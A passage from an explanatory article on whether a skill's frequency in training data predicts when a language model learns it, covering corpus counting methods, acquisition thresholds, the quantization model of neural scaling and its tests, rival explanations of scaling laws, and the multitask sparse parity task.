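# Frequency of a skill in training data as a predictor of when it is learned

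## What is counted, and when a skill counts as learned

Neural networks tend to learn what is common in their training data before what is rare. A language model, a network trained to predict the next word of a text, learns to predict everyday words before unusual ones. Researchers have turned this into a quantitative hypothesis that you can predict when a model will learn a skill from how often the skill is needed in the training data. A "skill" here is any ability or piece of knowledge that lowers the model's prediction error on some of its training examples, such as adding two numbers, closing a bracket, or knowing that Dante was born in Florence. Facts are the simplest skills to study because one can search for them in the data and then ask the model about them.

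If the hypothesis held exactly, we could predict from the data alone, before training began, when a model would learn each skill. How accurate such predictions are depends a good deal on what people count and what they accept as "learned".

### Why frequency should matter at all

A network starts as a large set of random numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. The training data consist of examples, which for a language model are passages of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss measures how poor the prediction was. The usual measure is surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. In base 2, a probability of one half gives a surprisal of 1, and a probability of one in a thousand gives about 10.

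Each training step averages the loss over a batch of examples and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that average fastest. It then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. A training run repeats this many thousands of times, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. Researchers test these checkpoints to find out what the model could do at different points in training.

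Frequency enters through the averaging. Suppose a skill helps on a fraction p of the examples. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, write the total loss as a sum over skills, each weighted by its p:

L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

The loss weights each skill by its frequency p, so the gradient does too. In this simplified model, the gradient for a skill is p times u, where u is the part of the skill still unlearned. Under plain gradient descent, u then shrinks as e^(−cpt), where t is the number of steps and c is a constant set by the step size. Reducing u to one tenth of its starting value requires the same value of pt for every skill, so a skill that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many steps.

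*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a model in which the relationship between a word's frequency and the speed of learning is exact. The model predicts the next word from the current word alone. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error in its predictions after a given word by one minus the product of the step size and that word's frequency. Real language models behave similarly. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) reports that under gradient descent, the loss falls more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones.

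The tenfold rule assumes that the two skills are equally hard and that neither interferes with learning the other. It also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models are generally trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter and weakens the link between how often a skill appears in the data and how quickly it is learned.

### Order, time, and whether

"Frequency predicts learning" can mean three things, which writers often conflate. The first is that a model learns a common skill before a rare one. The second is that a skill's frequency determines when the model learns it by some definite rule, such as the tenfold rule above. The third is that the model still hasn't learned skills below some frequency when training ends.

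Skills can be learned in order of frequency even when the time rule fails. Suppose one skill is ten times rarer than another and is learned second, but takes only twice as long to learn. The order matches the prediction, but the predicted learning time, ten times as long, is too high by a factor of five. The quantization model, a theory in which knowledge comes in indivisible units called quanta, builds on the claim about order.

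It is harder to separate when a skill is learned from whether it is learned at all. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 1.1 billion tokens of text and varied the proportion of sentences comparing two countries by area. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression to the model's answers to see whether the true areas explained them or a simpler cue did, such as which country the question named first. With 1% comparison sentences, the true areas began to help explain the answers within the first 1,000 steps. With 0.1%, this took about 2,500 steps, and with 0.01% it did not happen.

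The first tenfold cut delayed the skill, and the second may simply have delayed it past the end of the run. Chan and colleagues instead read the result as a minimum below which learning fails, but a finite run can't rule out a longer delay.

### Use frequency, exposure count and mixture share

In this literature, "frequency" can mean any of three quantities. Use frequency, the p in the formula above, is the fraction of training examples on which a skill helps. The exposure count is the number of such examples the model has processed by a given point in training. Mixture share is the fraction of the whole training set that covers one skill or one body of facts.

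In a hypothetical training run, a model reads 100 million examples once, in 100,000 steps of 1,000 examples each. One million of the examples are short biographies of 10,000 fictional people, with 100 for each person. The biographies' mixture share is 1%, and the use frequency of the facts about any one person is 100 in 100 million, or one in a million. The model has had about 50 exposures to each person halfway through the run and 100 by the end.

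| Change to the training set | Mixture share | Use frequency, one person | Exposures by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| Twice as many people, same number of biographies | 1% | 1 in 2 million | 50 |
| Another 100 million examples of other text | 0.5% | 1 in 2 million | 100 |
| Model reads the whole set twice | 1% | 1 in 1 million | 200 |

In the third row, diluting the biographies with other text halves their share but leaves their count unchanged, so it can show which of the two a model responds to. The experiment by Chan and colleagues could not show this, because with a fixed total of tokens, the share and count rise and fall together. Some skills have almost no mixture share. For example, knowing how to close a bracket may help on one example in twenty, although hardly any text is about brackets.

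The number of exposures to a skill is roughly the skill's frequency in the data times the number of examples seen. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates a child's exposures to a word in the same way, by multiplying the number of words heard per month, the age in months at which the child learns the word, and the word's share of speech. This calculation assumes that exposures come at an even rate. When developers publish the order of the training data, exposures can be counted directly. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) does this for OLMo, a family of models with public data and checkpoints, by reconstructing the training batches and counting exposures up to each checkpoint, which requires no assumption about their spacing.

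### How to count a fact in a corpus

The most literal way to count mentions of Dante's birth in Florence is to search for a string such as "Dante was born in Florence". *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) made this practical for corpora of trillions of tokens. Its index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All the places where a given string starts are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program gets the count by finding the first and last and subtracting their places in the list. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

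The index counts only exact matches, so it misses a rewording such as "Dante, a native of Florence". Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used it to count sentences from novels and treats the result as a minimum, because a curly quotation mark or a moved line break is enough to lose a match and the index omits the last stage of the OLMo-2 models' training data. Long strings are the most likely to be missed, and a 140-word paragraph typically returns zero even when the corpus holds many copies of the book. A zero can also mean that the server was down, so Nik Khah starts every batch of queries with the first words of *Pride and Prejudice*, which must be in the corpus. *Counting Clues* (2025), which counts the names of diagnoses, has to combine variants of even a single name in its queries, because a capital letter or a leading space changes the tokens and therefore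 the count.

Paraphrase is the larger problem, and the usual solution is to count how often the subject of a fact and its answer appear together. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, count a fact whenever both names, or their known aliases, appear in the same sentence, even if the sentence does not state the relation. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, count the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence.

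This method overcounts how often a fact is stated. Kandpal and colleagues sampled 300 trivia questions and read one counted document for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, 27% had something relevant, and 40% had nothing. A count of 100 documents therefore represents roughly 33 statements of the fact.

Names are also ambiguous. "Buffalo" can refer to a city, an animal or a football team. Entity linking software decides which one a mention refers to. Kandpal and colleagues ran it over 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) supplemented entity linking on English Wikipedia with hyperlinks and a method for working out what phrases like "the team" refer to. This found more correct mentions than string search for 66% to 80% of 1,000 test entities, depending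 on which version of string search it was compared with. A language model judged more than 97% of its results correct, compared with 27% for a search that covered every known alias and ignored capitalization. Of the measures compared, the number of passages mentioning both subject and answer also tracked the model's accuracy best, ahead of counts of either name alone and Wikipedia page views.

If a method overcounts every fact threefold, the ranking of facts stays the same and the claim about order can still be tested, but any estimate of how many exposures a fact needs will be three times too high. Errors that differ from fact to fact are worse, since they scramble the ranking. Kandpal and colleagues drop facts with zero counts as probable linking errors, and *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same. This is reasonable, but it removes some of the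 rarest facts, and the claim about whether a fact is learned at all is mostly about those.

A researcher who lacks the right corpus can sometimes use another. Kandpal and colleagues found that counts for the same trivia facts in five corpora had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 (1 would mean identical rankings). Counts of exact sentences agreed much less in Nik Khah's study, which found a correlation of only 0.15 between two corpora for 747 sentences from six novels. All these methods require a name or a string to search for, so estimating the frequency of an abstract skill such as arithmetic is harder.

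### Reading the acquisition time off a curve

Test each checkpoint, plot the scores against training steps or tokens, and the result is a learning curve. The acquisition time is the point at which the curve first crosses a stated threshold. An absolute threshold is a fixed score, say 50% correct. A relative threshold is a fixed fraction of the best score that the same model ever reaches. Here is an invented curve for the fictional biographies:

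| Training step | Exposures per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 4% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 15% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 32% |
| 40,000 | 40 | 43% |
| 60,000 | 60 | 52% |
| 80,000 | 80 | 58% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 60% |

With an absolute threshold of 50%, the model learned the biographies at step 60,000, after 60 exposures per person. With a relative threshold of half its best score, which is 30%, it learned them at step 30,000, after 30 exposures per person. With an absolute threshold of 80%, it never learned them. The acquisition time under a relative threshold also depends on later training. If training had continued until the model reached 80%, half its best score would be 40%, and the acquisition time would move to step 40,000, even though the scores already in the table would be the same.

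Relative thresholds are still useful because some words are hard to predict from context even when the model knows them well. A single fixed cutoff would date the learning of those words too late or miss it entirely. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) measured the surprisal of 611 words at about 200 points in training and fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to each word. They set each word's cutoff halfway between the surprisal of a random guess and the lowest surprisal the model reached for that word.

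The case for an absolute threshold is stronger for tasks with right and wrong answers. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed simple tasks through about 20 checkpoints per model and asked whether different models learn them in the same order. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.86 with an absolute threshold of 50%, and 0.79 with a stricter threshold of 80% held for three consecutive checkpoints. Relative thresholds gave 0.53 and 0.50. They explain that a weak model can reach half of its own low best score early on without being able to do the task. Some of the gap may also come from how they ranked unlearned tasks. They tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, so tasks that no model learned increase the agreement. With a relative threshold, almost no tasks are ranked last in this way.

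The choice of score can matter even more than the threshold. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), the log-probability of the correct answer reached the midpoint between its starting and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than the task counted as learned by accuracy. At that point, the models typically answered 0% to 15% of the questions correctly.

Gottesman and colleagues found that models also forget facts between checkpoints, even frequent ones. For this reason, *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) dates a fact from the first checkpoint after which its score stays above the threshold. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) instead uses the point where a fitted curve crosses the threshold, and repeats the fit on resampled test items to see how much the date varies. In one OLMo-2 model, simple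 copying crossed its threshold at 11 billion tokens, give or take one billion, while a harder behaviour crossed at 338 billion, with an interval from 254 to 480 billion. If the fitted curve levels off below the threshold, the behaviour gets no date and is treated as censored, meaning that it had not been learned when observation stopped.

Christoph and colleagues doubt that facts can be clearly divided into learned and not learned, because a model may guess a fact from related ones, or get it right and later get it wrong. They model the probability of a correct answer as a smooth function of the exposure count and don't define an acquisition time.

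### Power law distributions

Frequencies in language are extremely uneven. In OLMo-2's training data, Chan and colleagues counted 441 million mentions of China and 6.8 million of Luxembourg, a ratio of about 65, and most of the 215 countries and territories on their list are in a long tail of rarely mentioned names. A power law describes this shape: the frequency of the k-th most common item is proportional to k raised to a fixed negative power. For skills, let that frequency be proportional to k^−(alpha+1), so that a larger alpha means a steeper fall. Words roughly follow Zipf's law, in which frequency is proportional to 1/k, and this is the case alpha = 0. (Kunstner and Bach, and Liu and colleagues in *Physics of Skill Learning*, call the whole exponent alpha, so their values are larger by one.)

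| Rank k | Frequency relative to rank 1, alpha = 0 | alpha = 0.5 | alpha = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/32 | 1/100 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 1/10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/32,000 | 1/1,000,000 |

Under the tenfold rule, the same table shows that the hundredth skill takes 10,000 times as long to learn as the first when alpha = 1, and 100 times as long when alpha = 0.

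Alpha also determines what share of the data the rare items make up. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words that follows Zipf's law exactly, the ten most common words make up about 30% of running text, and those ranked below 100 still make up 47%. With alpha = 1, the top ten would make up 94%, and those ranked below 100 less than 1%. A model of ordinary text therefore cannot reach a low average loss by learning only the common words.

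## The quantization model: skills learned in order of frequency

Developers plan large training runs with scaling laws, empirical formulas in which a model's loss falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data or the number of training steps. Because text is partly unpredictable, the loss has a floor, and the power law describes only the excess loss above it. This excess falls smoothly over several orders of magnitude, but individual abilities can appear suddenly as models grow.

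One theory explains both observations by assuming that networks learn many separate skills in order of frequency. The network learns each skill suddenly, but the loss averaged over all of them falls smoothly. If the theory is right, every scaling law is indirect evidence that frequency determines the order of learning.

### Hutter's memorizing learner

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner whose error falls as a power law. Each training example shows it one feature, such as a word, together with a label that never changes for that feature. The learner memorizes every pair. It answers correctly if it has met the feature before and fails if it has not. Its expected error after n examples is therefore the chance that the next example brings something new:

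error = sum over all features of p(1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the frequency of a feature, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that the feature was missing from all n examples so far. Features much more common than 1 in n have almost certainly appeared already, and most of the error comes from features with frequencies near 1 in n. As n grows, the error shifts to rarer features.

When the k-th feature has frequency proportional to k^−(alpha+1), the error after n examples falls as n^−(alpha/(alpha+1)). For alpha = 1, the error falls as one over the square root of n, and is about 9% after 100 examples and 0.9% after 10,000.

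In this model, frequency only loosely determines the order in which features are learned, because the learner needs to see a feature just once to learn it, and which features it sees is random. If one feature is twice as common as another, the learner has only a two in three chance of seeing it first. If it is ten times as common, the chance is ten in eleven.

Hutter also tried other frequency distributions. If a finite number of features are all equally common, the error falls exponentially. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, much more steeply than any power law, the error still follows a power law, 1/n. So in this model, a power law in the error doesn't imply a power law in the frequencies. The exponent is more informative, because the scaling laws he wanted to explain had exponents below one half, which power law frequencies can produce.

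Hutter tried the formula on the first 20,469 words of a book and found a reasonable but imperfect fit. The book has a finite vocabulary, so the error eventually falls faster than the power law. He calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for the scaling laws.

### Three hypotheses about quanta

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, put skills in place of Hutter's features and required many examples of each instead of one. They call each of these skills a quantum, after Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out a small algorithm. Their theory rests on three hypotheses:

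1. Prediction breaks down into discrete quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which quanta it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Larger models and longer training runs get further down the same list.
3. The frequencies at which prediction calls on the quanta follow a power law.

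The second hypothesis is about a quantum's usefulness, which is how often it helps multiplied by how much it helps each time. If every quantum helps by the same amount each time, as Michaud and colleagues assume in their main derivation, ordering quanta by usefulness is the same as ordering them by frequency.

### From quanta to power laws

Suppose that each example calls on exactly one quantum. The average loss on those examples is b before the network learns the quantum and a afterwards. A network that knows the n most common quanta then has the loss

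L = a + (b − a) × (total frequency of the quanta it lacks)

The k-th quantum has a frequency proportional to k^−(alpha+1), and all the frequencies add up to 1. The frequencies beyond rank n add up to a total roughly proportional to n^−alpha, so the excess loss, L − a, is a power law in the number of quanta learned.

Michaud and colleagues then work out how many quanta a model can learn with a given number of parameters, amount of data or number of training steps, taking each resource separately.

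**Parameters.** If every quantum takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for N/C quanta. The excess loss falls as N^−alpha.

If a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it, and the training set has D examples, the last quantum it learns is the one whose frequency p satisfies D × p = τ. The number of quanta it learns is then proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(alpha+1)), and the excess loss falls as D^−(alpha/(alpha+1)).

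**Training steps.** If the time to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p, as in the tenfold rule, and the most common quantum takes T steps, then the n-th most common takes T × n^(alpha+1) steps. The excess loss falls with the number of steps at the same rate as with data.

If alpha = 1, the constant is about 1.645, so the most common skill helps on 61% of examples, the second on 15% and the tenth on 0.6%. If τ = 1,000, a million examples contain at least τ uses of each of the 24 most common skills.

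| Training examples | Rarest frequency that reaches the threshold | Skills learned | Excess loss, as a share of its starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 2 | 24% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 24 | 2.5% |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 246 | 0.25% |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 2,465 | 0.025% |

Going from a million examples to a hundred million raises the number of skills from 24 to 246 and cuts the excess loss tenfold. A hundredfold increase in parameters would make room for a hundred times as many skills and cut the excess loss a hundredfold.

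The high threshold also makes skills follow the order of frequency much more strictly than in Hutter's model. The time needed to collect 1,000 examples of a skill varies by chance by only about 3%, so a skill that is 20% more common than another will almost always reach the threshold first.

### What the derivation assumes

| Assumption | Where it enters |
|---|---|
| Each example calls on exactly one quantum | Writing the loss as a simple sum over quanta |
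| Every quantum cuts the loss by the same amount, b − a | Ranking by frequency, and the loss after n quanta |
| Every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C | The power law in parameters |
| Every quantum needs the same number of examples, τ | The power law in data |
| Learning time is proportional to 1/p | The power law in training steps |
| Quanta are independent, so none has to wait for another | An order that depends on frequency alone |

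Some of these assumptions can be relaxed with little effect on the result. Michaud and colleagues also work out a case in which the loss before learning is −log p, so that learning a rare quantum reduces the loss more each time it is used. The overall loss then follows a power law with a logarithmic correction that fades as n grows. Quanta are still learned in order of frequency, because frequency falls faster from common to rare quanta than the gain per use rises.

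The predicted exponents change more when some quanta need more examples or parameters than others. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, let the number of examples needed to learn a quantum grow with its rank k as k^δ. The data exponent then changes from alpha/(1+alpha) to alpha/(1+alpha+δ). With alpha = 1 and δ = 1, it is one third instead of one half, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts the excess loss by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10. If the number of parameters a quantum needs grows as k^δ, the parameter exponent is alpha/(1+δ). The loss still follows a power law in both cases, but we can't infer alpha from the curve without knowing how these requirements vary across quanta.

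The theory also treats parameters and data as separate limits, and whichever is reached first limits learning. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks in practice learn more from the same data, and that some quanta may depend on others.

In the derivation for data, τ counts different examples in the training set, so reading the set a second time adds exposures but doesn't make any new quanta learnable. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that read the same text many times, and concludes that parameters and unique data jointly limit the number of skills learned. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to explain why a more expressive network architecture should make better use of its training data.

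### The test on Pythia

Michaud and colleagues showed that networks follow the theory fairly well on multitask sparse parity, an artificial task they built to satisfy the theory's assumptions. They then measured the loss of seven Pythia language models on about 10 million tokens. These models have 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and were trained on about 300 billion tokens of public text. The average loss of the six smaller models fell as a power law in the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model was off the trend, and they left it out of the fit.

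In the theory, the parameter exponent equals alpha, so alpha would be 0.083, which gives the distribution a very long tail. By the formula above, the most common quantum would help on about 8% of tokens, and a model that had learned the million most common quanta would still lack the relevant one on 30% of tokens. Cutting the excess loss tenfold would take about ten trillion times as much data.

#### Monogenic and polygenic tokens

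If each token depends on one quantum, its loss should stay high in small models and drop at the size where models first learn that quantum. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens like this, but more often the loss on a token fell at several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if it depends on a single quantum and polygenic if it depends on several, each of which improves the prediction a little.

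Most tokens in ordinary text appear to be polygenic, which conflicts with the assumption of one quantum per example. Token losses also don't fall into two groups, learned and unlearned, as they would if the simple theory applied directly. Very low losses are by far the most common, but most of the average loss comes from tokens with a surprisal of 5 to 10 bits.

The distinction is hard to test because it can accommodate any curve, with a sudden drop counting as one quantum and a gradual decline as many. Some of the sudden drops may also be noise, because each model size was trained only once. Michaud and colleagues admit this, and call discreteness "probably our riskiest assumption". They say it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth than to suppose most tokens depend on many hidden quanta.

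#### Clustering tokens by gradient

Michaud and colleagues use gradients to find quanta, a necessary first step in estimating their frequencies. If a network uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, the same parameters should matter for both, so the gradients for the two tokens should point in similar directions.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" chose 10,000 tokens to which the smallest Pythia model gave a probability above 90%, leaving out tokens that the model could have copied from earlier in the passage. For each token, the paper computed the gradient of the loss, scaled it to unit length and measured its angle to every other gradient. A clustering algorithm then grouped tokens whose gradients had small angles between them. Many of the clusters were coherent. For example, one contained tokens that continue a numbered sequence, whatever the number. Most clusters contained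 a single repeated token, but usually in contexts where the reason for predicting it was the same.

If clusters correspond to quanta, their sizes should reflect how often the quanta are used. Plotted against rank on logarithmic axes, the sizes should fall along a line with slope −(alpha+1), or −1.08. Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many different numbers of clusters and measured a slope of −1.24 along the upper edge of the resulting curves, between ranks 100 and 1,000. They estimated the uncertainty to be at least 0.2, so they consider the result compatible with the theory.

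This is a weak test because a margin of 0.2 on either side of −1.24 allows any alpha from 0.04 to 0.44, which covers most exponents fitted to language models. The margin may also be too small, since the method gave a slope of about −1.1 on the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4. If the method erred in the same direction on Pythia, the true slope would be steeper than −1.24 and further from the prediction.

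The sample also has too few tokens for the ranks they used. If alpha is 0.083, a random sample of 10,000 tokens should contain the quantum at rank 100 about five times and the one at rank 1,000 less than once. Selecting tokens that the model already predicts well raises these counts, but probably no more than doubles them. Liu and colleagues add in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that researchers can only identify quanta after the fact, and that the quanta they find often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

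The predicted slope is uncertain. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the same Pythia losses with a floor on the loss, which the original fit had left out, and the exponent nearly doubled. That would make the expected slope about −1.16, which is closer to the measured one, but a prediction that depends this much on the choice of fit can't strongly support the theory.

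Another prediction of the theory can be tested without clustering. The data exponent is alpha/(1+alpha), so it must always be smaller than the parameter exponent, alpha. Michaud and colleagues compared published exponents but found them too messy to test this. Barkeshli and colleagues refit the losses of Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to measure scaling laws, and got exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. With a parameter exponent of 0.35, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.26.

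The clustering test's biggest limitation here is that it uses one finished model, so it measures how common skills are but not when the model learned them. Even a perfect match would have supported only the hypothesis about frequencies, without showing whether the model learned the larger clusters first.

### Does learning come in discrete steps?

The claim that a network has either learned a skill or not is separate from the claim about order, and later work has tested the first claim more directly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduced a method that splits the combined movement of all a network's parameters between two checkpoints into separate directions, and estimates how much movement along each direction changed the loss on each token. A polygenic token, which depends on several skills, then has several loss curves, and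 a sudden drop in one of them is visible even if the total loss falls smoothly.

They tried this on a network with 9 million parameters learning to add three-digit numbers. Some of the skills needed are specific to a digit position, while carrying a 1 applies across positions. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, the clusters matched the digit positions but not carrying, and no cluster had much more than half of its tokens involving a carry. When they grouped tokens by the separated curves, 97% of the tokens in one cluster involved a carry. In a network with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the clusters matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

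Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted "hidden breakthroughs", which come after the overall loss has levelled off. On the addition task, 35.5% of clusters from the separated curves had one, while none of the clusters from the ordinary loss curves did. This shows that a flat average can hide a good deal of learning. The result is weaker evidence that the learning is sudden, because they date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The plots do show some abrupt drops. Both networks had only three layers, and the method needs far more closely spaced checkpoints than large training runs usually save.

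Minniti and colleagues modify the quantization model's rule for when a skill is learned. They derive a learning time proportional to κ/p, where p is the skill's frequency and κ measures how hard the skill is for a network that already has certain other skills. If κ is the same for every skill, a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn (the tenfold rule). If κ varies, a network can learn an easy, rare skill before a hard, common one.

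In one experiment, a network was trained on 64 tasks that differed in frequency but had the same form, to hold difficulty constant. Each task was to determine whether two particular bits in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each task fell sharply at its own time, while the average loss over all tasks took 22.6 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical single task. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. This correlation is strong, but frequency didn't fully determine the order even in this setup, which is close to a best case for the theory.

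Minniti and colleagues then trained a small language model to write numbers in English words, from 300 examples, and divided its training history into 13 units. Three of these had almost finished developing by the first saved checkpoint, and the others rose in separate bands between about step 250 and step 1,500. In a finer breakdown into 22 units, the later ones tended to be rarer. The method builds in part of the discreteness by requiring every unit to be either on or off for each example, but nothing forced the units to develop in steps. They have not tested the approach on natural language, and they say it is unclear whether complex skills are learned whole or build up from many half-learned routines.

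There is decent evidence that small networks learn some simple skills abruptly, but it is still a conjecture that everything large language models learn is made up of such skills.

### Power laws from other causes

The strongest argument for the quantization model was that it explained the scaling laws. That argument is much weaker if the same power laws appear even when skill frequencies don't follow a power law.

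Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on random walks. They connected 8,192 points at random with about 50,000 links and generated sequences by walking from point to point, choosing each next link at random. Every point has a similar number of links, so the walk visits all of them about equally often. Neither the points nor the steps between them have power law frequencies. The transformers' loss in predicting the next point still fell as a power of both model size and amount of data, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. For data, the power law's squared error was 24 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve.

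Some of this needs no special explanation. Estimating the probabilities of the steps by counting them gives an excess loss that falls as 1/D. Hutter likewise noted that random labels produce a 1/n term even with a finite number of features. However, the transformers' exponent of 0.75 doesn't match that baseline, and counting doesn't account for model size.

A defender of quanta could reply that the network may divide the task into its own parts, whose frequencies do follow a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues raise a related possibility, that power laws develop in the network's internal activations, but leave it open. They also warn that their fits are sensitive to the range of data included. When they trained on increasingly complex artificial text, the parameter exponent fell from 0.98 for text generated from word pairs to 0.50 for text written by a two-layer transformer. So even if the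 data don't cause the power law, they affect how steep the curve is.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found another way that scaling can arise, this time with model size. A language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, and many more concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. It can do this through superposition, which means giving features overlapping directions. Liu, Liu and Gore studied a small network trained to compress a long list of features into m dimensions and then restore it, and they varied how much the directions overlapped.

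With little overlap, the network represents roughly the m most common features and omits the rest. Its loss is the total frequency of the omitted features, as in the quantization model, and follows a power law only if the frequencies do. With strong overlap, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference between them. When many directions share m dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, so the loss also falls as 1/m. This held whether frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly. The exponent depended on alpha only when frequencies were very uneven, with alpha above about 0.5.

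Real language models appear to be in the second situation. Across four model families, including Pythia, Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for the number of dimensions, close to the predicted 1. Frequency still matters in their network because common features suffer less interference. But rare features are represented badly rather than absent, which is hard to reconcile with a strict division into learned and unlearned skills. They did not study how the loss falls with data or training steps, so their result challenges the quantization model's account of how loss falls with model size but does not settle the order in which skills are learned.

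A third explanation concerns training time. The last operation in a language model, called softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities. According to *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026), when one next word is nearly certain, the gradient shrinks as a power of the remaining error, so learning keeps slowing. The loss then falls as training time to the power −1/3, without any power law in the data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that the losses of the Pythia models, in which Michaud and colleagues looked for quanta, agree with this after each training step is weighted by its step size. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds the same exponent in small models when the softmax is inside the attention mechanism, and describes the origin of scaling laws as still debated.

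Other theories also trace the power law to the data but do not assume indivisible skills. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent from two measured statistics of the text, and the prediction closely matches its experiments. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) bases its argument on how vocabulary and information grow with the length of a text. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), a network learns a rule once there is enough training data to reveal the rule's effect on correlations. Learning still has a threshold in this theory, but the threshold depends on the structure of the data as well as on frequency.

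### Why the loss curve cannot reveal the order

All these mechanisms predict a power law, so observing a power law does little to favour one mechanism over another. They could also operate together. For instance, superposition might limit small models, while the supply of rare examples might limit models trained on little data.

Differences in difficulty can also change the order in which skills are learned, even if the quantization model is right about everything else. In the earlier case with alpha = 1, suppose that half of the skills, chosen at random, need 100 examples each and the other half need 10,000. After a million examples, the network has learned the easy skills down to rank 77 and the hard ones only down to rank 7. Between those ranks, difficulty alone determines whether it has learned a skill. If the 70th skill is easy and the 8th is hard, the network learns the 70th first,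 although the 8th is 77 times as common.

Random differences in difficulty shift the whole loss curve upwards but leave its slope almost unchanged. The excess loss is about 4.4% of its starting value after a million examples and 0.43% after a hundred million, again a tenfold cut for a hundredfold increase in data. A researcher who saw only the loss would fit the same exponent with or without these differences. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher would need to know how frequent each skill is and when the network learned it.

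## Tests on artificial tasks, and the effect of the optimizer

In an artificial task, the researcher chooses how often each skill appears and can record when the network learns it. Michaud and colleagues built one such task, multitask sparse parity, to test the quantization model, and several later studies have reused it.

### Multitask sparse parity

The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. In a sparse parity problem, the answer is the parity of only a few bits in a long input string, and the network has to learn which ones. Multitask sparse parity mixes many such problems, called subtasks. Each input begins with control bits, exactly one of which is on, to indicate the subtask. The remaining bits are random task bits, and each subtask has its own fixed group of relevant ones.

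Here is a small version with four subtasks, eight task bits and three relevant bits per subtask:

| Control bits | Task bits | Subtask | Relevant positions | Bits there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | 01101001 | 2 | 2, 5, 7 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0010 | 01101001 | 3 | 1, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |

The task bits are the same in both rows, but the answers differ because the control bits select different positions. Finding only some of the relevant bits also doesn't improve a network's accuracy on parity. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits can still only guess, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time.

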